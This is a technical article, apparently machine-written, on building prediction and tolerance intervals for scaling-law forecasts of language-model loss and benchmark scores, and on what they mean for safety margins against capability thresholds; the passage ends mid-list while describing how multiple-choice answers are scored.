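# Prediction intervals for scaling-law forecasts of AI capability, and safety margins derived from them

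## What is being forecast and what an error bar on it claims

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the resources spent on training an AI model to the model's performance. Because training a large language model is expensive, developers train several small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a larger model they have not yet built. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) describes this as "derisking expensive training runs". The developer learns cheaply whether a training recipe is worth its full cost.

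The same forecasts matter for safety. Some rules and company frameworks define a capability threshold, a level at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. The developer then has to judge, before paying for a large training run, whether the resulting model will stay below that level. If the forecast is 60 points and the threshold corresponds to 65, the developer also needs to know how often forecasts of this kind are too low by five points or more. An error bar can provide that information, but only if it is the right kind.

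### From training compute to a benchmark score

The small models are called pilot runs, and the large one is called the target run. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a typical design in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 pilot models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and used them to forecast two target runs, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Together, the pilot runs used less than 1% of the computing power, or compute, of the two target runs.

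Each pilot run yields a loss and a downstream score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The downstream score is the model's result on a task benchmark, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, and the basic scaling law describes that fall:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. A sets the size of the excess loss above E, and α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as compute grows. The developer estimates E, A and α from the pilot runs. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). Bhagia and colleagues use a longer version with separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of tokens,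 because a large model trained briefly and a small model trained for a long time can use the same compute.

Capability thresholds do not concern loss, however, so the forecast needs another stage. A logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) converts the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy:

Acc(L) = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The floor c is the score expected from guessing, for example 0.25 on questions with four options. The ceiling u is usually close to 1. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets its steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fit an equivalent curve separately for each benchmark. Predicting loss from compute and then score from loss is called a two-stage forecast.

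Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest pilot run has a loss of 1.00, E is 0.40 and α is 0.15. A target run with 100 times the compute reduces the excess over E from 0.60 to 0.30, so the forecast loss is 0.70. With c = 0.25, u = 1, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.80, the pilot model answers about 34% of the questions correctly, and the forecast for the target run is about 80%. The developer has no data for most of the rise in accuracy.

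Forecast accuracy depends on what the developer wants to forecast. Gadre and colleagues predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, but that figure was an average over 17 tasks, and they had chosen tasks on which a small model already scored well above chance. They acknowledge that single tasks can be difficult to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no one family of curves fits them all. This is a problem for safety because a threshold for a dangerous capability will tend to depend on a few specific tasks, not a broad average.

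Some researchers fit the downstream score directly to compute, without predicting the loss first. A common choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses such a curve with a floor to forecast the largest models of a family from the smaller ones. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) prefer a power law for the logarithm of accuracy, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero.

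It is not clear whether direct or two-stage forecasts are better. Krajewski and colleagues argue that a two-stage forecast compounds the errors of its stages. On their models, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points. Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. Their two-stage forecasts missed by about 4 points on average, and a single-step forecast missed by more than 30. The two tests are hardly comparable, because Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of their fitted runs, while the two target runs of Bhagia and colleagues used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest pilot run. The single-step formulas also took different inputs.

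### Three intervals from the same data

Each formula gives a single number, and there are three common ways to put a range around it. Luko and Brown (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM International, distinguish them by purpose. A confidence interval gives a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as a mean. A prediction interval sets bounds for one or more future observations. A tolerance interval covers a specified proportion of a whole population.

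The differences are easiest to see without extrapolation. Suppose a developer trains the same model five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The five models score 58, 58, 60, 62 and 62 on a 100-point benchmark, and the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 65. (These numbers are invented.) The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is 2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% upper limits are as follows.

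| Upper limit | What should lie below it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The long-run average score of such runs | 60 + 2.132 × 2 × √(1/5) | 61.9 |
| Prediction | The score of one further run | 60 + 2.132 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) | 64.7 |
| Tolerance | The scores of at least 95% of further runs | 60 + 4.202 × 2 | 68.4 |

The factor 2.132 comes from Student's t-distribution, which is used because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The factor 4.202 comes from a table in Dimitri Kececioglu's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*. For the same five scores, the confidence limit is three points below the threshold, the prediction limit is just below it, and the tolerance limit is well above it.

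A developer who reads a confidence interval as a range for the next model will therefore be too optimistic. *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Local Linear Regression* (2016) gives the formula for the prediction interval, which shows why. Under the square root, it adds a 1/n term for uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks toward zero as the number of runs n grows, to a constant 1 for the scatter of individual runs. With 20 runs and the same mean and spread, the confidence limit would fall to 60.8 but the prediction limit only to 63.5, and no number of runs would bring the prediction limit below 63.3. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes the same point about forecasts of reoffending, where quadrupling a sample roughly halves a confidence interval but leaves a prediction interval almost as wide as before.

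*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores. It attributes most of their width to variation in scores among comparable models and less to estimation error, so more data of the same kind would not narrow them much.

The choice between a prediction limit and a tolerance limit depends on how often the developer will rely on the same fit. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of future outcomes on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives the example of an interval that captures 100% of future outcomes for half of those samples and 90% for the other half, which is a valid 95% prediction interval. A developer with an unlucky set of pilot runs has the 90% version and cannot tell. A tolerance limit guards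 against this by specifying two percentages, which *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes* (2025) calls β, the share of the population that the interval should contain, and γ, the confidence that it does. A prediction limit suits a single decision about one run, but a company that intends to clear many runs with the same fitted curve has good reason to want a tolerance limit, even though it will be very wide when there are few pilot runs.

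Published error bars on scaling laws often meet neither need. The shaded regions that Gadre and colleagues draw around a fitted loss curve are confidence intervals. Zhao and Ren illustrate extrapolation with a 90% band for the mean of the logarithm of excess loss, which holds only if the loss floor and the power law are correct. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 95% intervals for the average forecast error on larger held-out runs, computed by resampling those runs 10,000 times while keeping the fitted laws fixed. The paper states that these intervals leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws. None of these ranges applies to the score of one new model, and Krajewski and colleagues list calibrated prediction intervals among the things their work lacks.

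### Coverage, and which side of the interval matters

Coverage is the share of cases in which the stated interval contained the outcome, so 90% intervals should contain about 90 outcomes in 100. Researchers can measure coverage with hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from small runs and checked against larger runs that already exist.

Prediction intervals can have good overall coverage and still fail at long extrapolation distances. Suppose, as an invented example, that 16 of 20 hindcasts extend to ten times the pilot compute and four extend to a thousand times. If the intervals capture all 16 of the shorter forecasts and two of the four longer ones, overall coverage is 18 out of 20, which matches the stated 90%. But coverage is only 50% at a thousand times the pilot compute, the distance that matters for a frontier run. Developers should therefore ask for coverage at the distance they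 plan to extrapolate, although hindcasts are scarcest there.

Luko and Brown note that the standard methods assume a random sample from a population or a stable process. A target run is never a random draw from the population of pilot runs, since it is larger than all of them by design. The percentage attached to the interval therefore depends on the assumption that the same curve continues, which the pilot runs cannot fully test. Even if the curve does continue, the uncertainty grows with distance from the pilot runs.

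A capability threshold also makes positive forecast errors matter more than negative ones. Forecast error is the observed score minus the forecast score, so a positive error means the model is more capable than expected. A model can cross the threshold unnoticed only if the error is positive. The developer therefore needs a one-sided upper bound, a value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. For the five runs above, the one-sided 95% limit is 64.7, which is below the threshold of 65. A two-sided 95% prediction interval would end at 66.1, above the threshold, because it allots half of its 5% to unexpectedly low scores.

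The same applies when checking past forecasts. A two-sided 90% interval that misses 10% of the time has correct coverage, but if every miss is on the high side, outcomes exceed its upper end 10% of the time, twice the 5% a user would expect. A safety assessment should count misses above the upper end separately.

### The score and the ability behind it

Everything so far concerns the score that a tester will observe, but the threshold is meant to track what the model can actually do, or help a person do. A prediction interval for the score can have perfect coverage even if the score is a poor measure of that ability.

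Even an existing model's score is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues collected published results for 72 language models and found that scores for the same model on the same task differed between studies, typically by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often attribute the differences to prompts, model versions and the number of test samples. A difference of 0.1 is twice the distance between forecast and threshold in the example above. Scores also depend on the question format. When Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer option by the probability the model assigned to its text, small models showed steady progress. When the model had to pick the letter of the correct option, the capability did not appear until models had several billion parameters.

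Test scores often understate a model's ability, which is the unsafe direction of error. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation at test time that a tester uses to bring out a model's full capability. Weak elicitation lowers the score but not what a more determined user could obtain. An upper bound on the score is then not an upper bound on the ability, and more pilot runs under the same weak test will not reveal the difference.

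A forecast of capability can therefore go wrong in four main places:

- the fit, since the pilot runs determine the floor, amplitude and exponent only approximately, and the chosen formula may not hold at larger scale;
- the transition from loss to score, where a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in accuracy, particularly if the pilot models still score close to chance;
- measurement noise, from a limited number of test questions and from variation between random seeds and between the saved versions of a single run; and
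- differences between the pilot runs and the finished system, which often has further training and tools that the pilot models lacked. Bhagia and colleagues checked their forecasts against models that had not yet completed the last stage of pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later instruction tuning can reshape the scores that their laws describe.

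## How uncertainty in the fitted curve grows with extrapolation

A forecast first picks up error when the curve is fitted. A small error in the fitted slope becomes a large error in the forecast far from the pilot runs used for the fit. For a straight line, a short derivation shows how fast the error grows.

### A straight line through five pilot runs

Suppose a developer knows the irreducible loss E. The scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) then becomes a straight line when y, the natural logarithm of the excess loss L − E, is plotted against x, the base-10 logarithm of compute C. Each pilot run gives one point, and the points scatter around the line with standard deviation σ.

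Least-squares regression fits a line through the average point (x̄, ȳ) with an estimated slope b. The forecast for a target run at x₀ is therefore ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄). Three independent errors separate this forecast from the result:

- the target run's own scatter around the line, with variance σ²;
- the error in ȳ, which is an average of n runs, with variance σ²/n; and
- the error in the slope, which has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)² of the pilot runs from their average. The forecast multiplies this error by the distance x₀ − x̄, so its contribution is σ²(x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx.

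Adding the variances and taking the square root gives the half-width of the prediction interval:

t·σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The factor t now has n − 2 degrees of freedom, because fitting the line means estimating two constants from the same runs. The first two terms under the root also appear in the formula for repeated runs of a single model. The third term is new and grows with the square of the distance.

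For example, five pilot runs at 10^19, 10^19.5, 10^20, 10^20.5 and 10^21 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations counted in C) give x̄ = 20, Sxx = 2.5, and t = 3.182 for a two-sided 95% interval.

| Compute of the forecast run (FLOP) | Calculation | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (centre of the pilot runs) | 3.182 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0) | 3.5σ |
| 10^21 (largest pilot run) | 3.182 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.4) | 4.0σ |
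| 10^21.5 | 3.182 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.9) | 4.6σ |
| 10^23 | 3.182 × √(1 + 0.2 + 3.6) | 7.0σ |

If the runs scatter by 1% of the excess loss (an invented figure), the interval at 10^23 FLOP extends about 7% either way. Far from the pilot runs, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 2σ to each side. For a capability threshold, only the lower limit matters, because a lower loss means a more capable model. The one-sided 95% limit at 10^23 FLOP is 5.2σ below the forecast.

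The half-width grows modestly, doubling over a hundredfold extrapolation, because the calculation assumes that the line continues, that the scatter is the same at every scale, and that the developer knows E. The last assumption is the easiest to drop, and dropping it changes the result considerably.

### An unknown floor

In practice, the developer has to estimate E, A and α together from the pilot runs, and a change in one estimate can be largely offset by changes in the others. Raising the floor E leaves less excess loss above it. That excess must then shrink proportionally faster to match the same runs, so the estimated exponent α also rises. Over a narrow range of compute, the two changes nearly cancel in the fitted curve.

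Two curves with invented constants show the effect. The first is L = 1.500 + 1.000·(C/10^20)^(−0.10), and the second is L = 1.835 + 0.658·(C/10^20)^(−0.15).

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with floor 1.500 | Loss with floor 1.835 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.759 | 2.764 |
| 10^20 | 2.500 | 2.493 |
| 10^21 | 2.294 | 2.301 |
| 10^23 | 2.001 | 2.068 |

The two curves differ in predicted loss by at most 0.007 at the five pilot runs. If losses scatter by 0.01 from run to run, we can't distinguish the curves with five runs. At 10^23 FLOP they differ by 0.067, and reaching the loss that the first curve predicts there would take almost ten times as much compute on the second curve.

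A linear approximation around the first curve gives the corresponding interval, where σ is now the scatter in the loss itself. The 95% half-width at 10^23 FLOP is less than 5σ if the developer knows the floor and about 27σ if they estimate it from the same five runs. Most of the increase comes from the trade-off, but some comes from t, which rises from 3.182 to 4.303 because the developer now fits three constants to five runs.

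### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Developers usually fit the longer formula, with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L(N, D) = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂)

This curve has five constants, which leaves more room for a change in one to offset a change in another. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined how much the choice among nearly equal fits matters for real sets of pilot runs.

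They started from the standard fitting procedure, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022 with the Chinchilla model. The procedure compares the logarithms of predicted and observed losses and penalizes the differences using the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The average penalty is called the fitting loss, which is separate from the language models' own loss. An optimizer starts from each point on a grid of possible constants and adjusts them until it can't reduce the fitting loss any further. The developer keeps the constants with the lowest fitting loss.

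The fitting loss has many local minima, so the best result on the grid may not be the best possible fit. The procedure also returns a single set of constants, even if very different constants fit almost as well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the procedure to four published sets of runs, which they call scaling ladders:

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of Krajewski and colleagues on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 1.05 × 10^18 to 3.83 × 10^22 |
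| Delphi, from the Marin project | 81 | 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |

For each ladder of training runs, the curve was fitted from 3,125 starting points, a grid close to the original one, and the resulting fitting loss was recorded. A second search looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the ladder, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much compute a developer would need to reach a given loss.

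Mlodozeniec and Frei used a separate algorithm to bound the lowest possible fitting loss, and found that the loss of the standard fits exceeded the minimum by between 2% and 180%. If a standard fit is poor, many other curves will match or beat it, so better optimization would remove some of the disagreement between forecasts. Denser grids of starting points usually narrowed the range of forecasts, but not reliably. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of only 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. However, the search for extreme forecasts was also local, so the true ranges can only be wider.

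Better optimization would not remove the problem entirely. On ten synthetic data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the minimum fitting loss but differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute at 300 times the training range. They designed the data to be ambiguous, so this example shows that the problem can persist with near-optimal fits, but not how large it usually is.

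### What the branch-and-bound envelope guarantees

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the single curve with an envelope that contains the forecasts of all near-optimal curves. They compute it by branch and bound, a method that covers the whole range of possible constants without testing every combination.

The algorithm starts with one large box that gives a range for each constant. After a change of variables, raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss of a pilot run, so two opposite corners of the box give the lowest and highest losses that any curve in it predicts for that run. If the observed loss lies outside this range, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end of the range. Combining these minimum errors over all pilot runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss inside the box. If that bound is higher than the lowest fitting loss found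 so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

To find the upper edge of the envelope at a target scale, the algorithm repeatedly examines the box with the highest possible forecast, stopping when that box contains only near-optimal curves. To find the lower edge, it does the same with the lowest possible forecast. For a formula with three constants, finding each edge took less than a minute. For five constants at tight tolerances, the search exceeded the computing budget, so the figures of 14 to 146 come from local search and only the synthetic example has a certified envelope.

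The certificate means that all near-optimal curves of the chosen form, within the chosen search range, give forecasts inside the envelope. It does not establish a coverage probability for the envelope.

The envelope's width depends on a tolerance that the user picks, such as 1% of the minimum fitting loss, and not on the noise in the runs. As a rough comparison, in ordinary least squares with ten runs and three constants, the usual approximate 95% confidence region includes every curve whose squared error is up to about 2.9 times the minimum. A 1% tolerance allows only 1.01 times the minimum, so the envelope could easily be too narrow, even as a range for the average curve. With 123 runs and five constants, the confidence region extends only to about 1.1 times the minimum.

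The envelope also omits the scatter of the target run, which the constant 1 represents in the straight-line formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that they treat each ladder as a single set of results and do not model the randomness of training, which could change both the fitted law and the set of near-equal alternatives.

The envelope depends on the formula being correct, and in the synthetic example it is not. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data from two power laws joined at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, with an exponent of 0.47 before the join and 0.33 after it. They then fitted a single power law with a floor. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the certified envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the generating curve, calculated from their published constants, is at about 0.045, far below the envelope. In the fitted curves, the slower improvement after the join appears as the approach to a floor,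 but the generating curve has no floor. A developer who relied on the envelope would have made the unsafe error of underestimating the model.

### The Chinchilla confidence interval

The fitting step can also produce an interval that is much too narrow, as an earlier dispute shows. In the 2022 Chinchilla work, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best division of compute between model size and training data. They estimated an exponent, a = β/(α + β), that describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute, where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. From the five-constant fit, they reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

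In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure and fitted 240 of them. Their estimate of a was 0.513, with an 80% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs.

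The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over the data points instead of summing it, which made the quantity being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped early. It also stopped early when they refitted the curve to resampled data to obtain the interval, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and appeared very precise. Besiroglu and colleagues report that one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

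As expected from the trade-off, the replication also has a higher floor than the original fit (1.817 against 1.693) and a larger exponent for data (0.366 against 0.285). It estimates the amplitude of the data term at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, so the runs barely determine that constant on its own. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.92 with the original constants and 1.97 with the replication's.

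Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested whether the replication's wider interval was an artefact of copying data imprecisely from a figure. They recovered 115 runs from the drawing coordinates stored in the published file, refitted the formula and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide, which agrees closely with the replication. Their central estimate was about 0.50, so the main Chinchilla finding, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, still stands.

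Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants already found, instead of fitting each resample independently. The confirmed cause is still the optimizer stopping early, but both mistakes keep the refits from moving far enough to show how uncertain the fit is. An implausibly narrow interval is therefore a reason to check the optimizer before trusting the forecast.

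Even the corrected interval covers only an exponent, not the loss of the next model.

### Delphi and the 0.2% error

One long extrapolation was nevertheless very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, used the smaller models in its Delphi set to forecast the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP of compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the published description of one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss after an extrapolation of about 300 times in compute. Marin had pre-registered the forecast, recording it in advance so that it could not choose a favourable curve afterwards.

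Delphi is one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that differed at least 14-fold in compute. Both results can be true, partly because they use different units. Loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in loss can correspond to a larger error in compute. If the excess loss is X and the loss is wrong by δ, the equivalent factor in compute is approximately:

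(1 + δ/X)^(1/α)

In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.5 above its floor, and the exponent α is 0.05. An error of 0.2% in the loss is then 0.005, or 1% of the excess over the floor. This is equivalent to a factor of 1.01^20, or about 1.2, in compute. If the excess were only 0.1, the same error would be equivalent to a factor of about 2.7.

The units explain only part of the difference. With the same invented constants, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to about 0.06 in loss, which is twelve times the error of 0.005. The rest arises because Marin tested one curve against one outcome, while Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the spread among the curves that the data allow. One of those curves can predict the outcome closely even when others that fit the data equally well would have missed it.

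Marin may also have faced less ambiguity about which curve to fit. Its description gives neither the fitted formula nor an interval, but if the formula had fewer free constants than the five-constant law, fewer alternative curves would fit the data. The Delphi recipe also sets each run's learning rate by a fixed rule that depends on the length of training. This should help the runs follow a single curve by avoiding separate tuning errors at each scale.

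The Delphi forecast is good evidence that a 300-fold extrapolation of loss can work when the training recipe is consistent, but weak evidence of how often it does. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Setting a safety margin also requires estimating the forecast error in advance, and no one could have inferred the 0.2% error from the pilot runs.

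### When the formula is wrong

If the true curve bends beyond the pilot runs, more runs of the same size will only narrow the prediction interval around the wrong value.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2022 paper by Caballero and colleagues, offers a formula for curves that bend. It joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it reads:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute, and y is the loss or error. The constant a is the floor and b is an amplitude. The exponent is c₀ well below the break at d and c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. The synthetic curve of Mlodozeniec and Frei is a simple case with a sharp break and no floor.

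Each break adds three constants to the fitted curve, so a curve with one break has six. Pilot runs that can hardly determine a floor will determine six constants even less well. If the break lies above the largest pilot run, the runs contain little or no information about where it is. A developer can use the broken form to check whether the pilot runs already show a bend, but not to rule out a later one.

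The standard formula also cannot represent overfitting. For a fixed amount of training data, it always predicts a lower loss from a larger model, but a model that is very large for its data can overfit, which raises its loss on new text. A forecast for a target run that repeats scarce data many times would depend on this part of the curve.

A shortcut in the fitting can also introduce bias. In an IsoFLOP analysis, a developer trains models of different sizes with the same compute, plots their losses against the logarithm of model size, and fits a parabola to find the best size. The developer repeats this at several compute budgets and fits a power law to the best sizes. The parabola only approximates the true curve at fixed compute, which under the five-constant formula is the sum of a falling exponential, from the parameter term, and a rising one, from the token term. This sum is symmetric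 around its minimum only if the two exponents are equal.

According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech et al., 2026), the parabola can give systematically wrong answers if the exponents differ, or if the tested sizes cover a wide range or are not centred on the minimum. Averaging over more runs does not remove this bias. If the bias varies from one compute budget to the next, it also changes the fitted exponent of the power law that sets the target model's size. The effect on the target's loss may still be small, because loss changes little near the best size.

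### Choosing pilot runs

A developer can reduce some of this uncertainty before starting the target run. In the example above, the straight-line formula shows how different choices would affect the forecast at 10^23 FLOP.

| Pilot runs | 95% half-width at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Five runs from 10^19 to 10^21 | 7.0σ |
| The same, without the run at 10^21 | 13.4σ |
| The same, without the run at 10^19 | 11.6σ |
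| Five evenly spaced runs from 10^18 to 10^21 | 5.8σ |
| Five evenly spaced runs from 10^19 to 10^22 | 4.8σ |
| Four runs at each of the original five levels | 2.9σ |

Removing the largest run from the fit worsens the forecast most, because it shortens the range of the data and moves its centre away from the target. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* demonstrates this effect on real runs from midtraining, a later stage of training. When readers remove the largest of the small runs from the fit, the forecasts for runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse, and the fit collapses if they remove more.

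Repeating the small runs narrows the interval more than extending their range does, and it uses less compute. Four runs at each level use four times the compute of the original five runs and reduce the half-width to 2.9σ. Extending the range to 10^22 uses about eight times the compute and reduces it to 4.8σ. But the formula assumes the line stays straight, so it doesn't account for the value of a larger run in testing whether it does. A developer who doubts the curve therefore has good reason to do the larger run.

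In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas found a similar trade-off in data on published models. Other things being equal, forecasts were most accurate when the pilot models were close in size to the target. But because results vary between random seeds, several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one. They also found that a developer can often forecast a model's performance from a single run of the same architecture by using some of the constants from other model families. This saves compute, but the forecast then depends on the families scaling alike.

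Their other main recommendation was to fit the law to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, as well as to the final losses. This improved accuracy substantially, but it does not justify a proportionally narrower interval, because checkpoints from one run share a random seed and data order, so their errors are correlated. Ten checkpoints from each of five runs still count as only five runs when estimating how a new run will differ from the curve. A developer who enters n = 50 in the formula will get an interval that is too narrow.

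## How steep accuracy transitions widen the forecast

Unlike loss, a benchmark score can change quickly with compute. If accuracy rises from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of compute, a small error in predicting where that rise occurs causes a large error in the forecast score.

### A twofold error in compute

Suppose a developer fits a logistic curve directly to x, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

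Acc(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − m)))

The numbers in this example are invented. The slope is 4 per decade, where a decade is a tenfold increase in compute. The midpoint m, at which the model answers half the questions correctly, is 25.5 in log10 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The floor is zero, as on tasks where a guess almost never succeeds. With this slope, accuracy climbs from 12% to 88% over the decade centered on the midpoint.

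*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that real benchmark scores generally follow compute in roughly this way. In its model, the curve is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty, so a test of one narrow skill should have a steeper curve than a broad exam.

Suppose the developer's uncertainty about m is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, a factor of two in compute. This uncertainty is modest compared with the disagreement Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits, although they extrapolated much further.

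At 10^25 FLOP, the central forecast for the score is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The risk is that the transition comes earlier than expected. There is a 5% chance that its midpoint, m, lies below 25.5 − 1.645 × 0.3 = 25.007, and a midpoint at that value would give a score of 49% at 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation at other scales gives the following limits.

| Compute (FLOP) | Lower 95% limit | Central forecast | Upper 95% limit |
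|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 10^24.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10^25 | 1.8% | 12% | 49% |
| 10^25.5 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 10^26 | 51% | 88% | 98% |

The uncertainty about the midpoint is the same in every row, but the range is less than two points wide at 10^24 FLOP and 76 points wide at the midpoint. These limits leave out uncertainty in the slope, scatter between training runs and test noise, so a full prediction interval would be wider.

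### Why a symmetric error bar misleads

At 10^25 FLOP, the upper limit is 37 points above the central forecast, while the lower limit is only 10 points below it. The interval is symmetric in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where the forecast is −2 ± 1.97. The logistic curve flattens near zero and steepens toward the middle, so the same change in log-odds moves accuracy less below the central forecast than above it.

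A common shortcut hides this by multiplying the standard deviation of m by the gradient of the curve at the central forecast, which is 4 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.42 per decade. One standard deviation in m becomes about 12.6 points, so the developer reports a 90% interval of 12% plus or minus 21 points. The lower end is negative, which is impossible, but the upper end of 33% is the more serious problem because it looks plausible. Under the developer's assumptions, the score has about a 14% chance of exceeding 33%, not the 5% implied by a 90% interval. If the capability threshold corresponded to a score of 40%, a developer using the symmetric interval would clear the run even though the correct upper limit, 49%, is above the threshold.

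The remedy is to find the limits for m first and then convert each one to a score. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also allows for lopsided errors in its 90% band for loss forecasts, leaving out the most extreme 5% of past errors at each end. The central figure needs a label too, because the median forecast is 12% while the average over all the possible midpoints is about 17%.

### Pilot runs at the floor

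The example so far assumes that the developer has located the transition to within a factor of two. The developer cannot estimate it that precisely from pilot runs that score at chance level.

Suppose the largest pilot run uses 10^24 FLOP and answers none of 500 questions correctly. This result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true accuracy of up to 0.6%. With a known slope of 4, the midpoint m could be no lower than 25.28, and the score at 10^25 FLOP could be no higher than 25%. But the slope cannot be estimated from runs at the floor. With a slope of 8, m could be as low as 24.64 and the score at 10^25 FLOP as high as 95%. The result also sets no upper limit on m, so the ability might not appear at any affordable scale. The pilot data therefore fit almost any score for the target run.

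Multiple-choice tests make early progress even harder to detect. With four options, a model at 10^24.5 FLOP on the example curve, one decade below the midpoint, would score 1.4 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The sampling error on 500 questions is about 2 points, so the developer would probably see no progress.

### From log-likelihood to a right or wrong answer

Where runs do score above chance, the score can still follow compute less closely than the loss does. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point in the calculation of accuracy at which predictability disappears. They scored five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, question by question. A standard program turns a model's output into a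 mark in four steps:

1. It takes the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer among everything it could write.
2. It converts the logarithm back to a probability.
3. It divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. It marks the question correct if that share is the largest.

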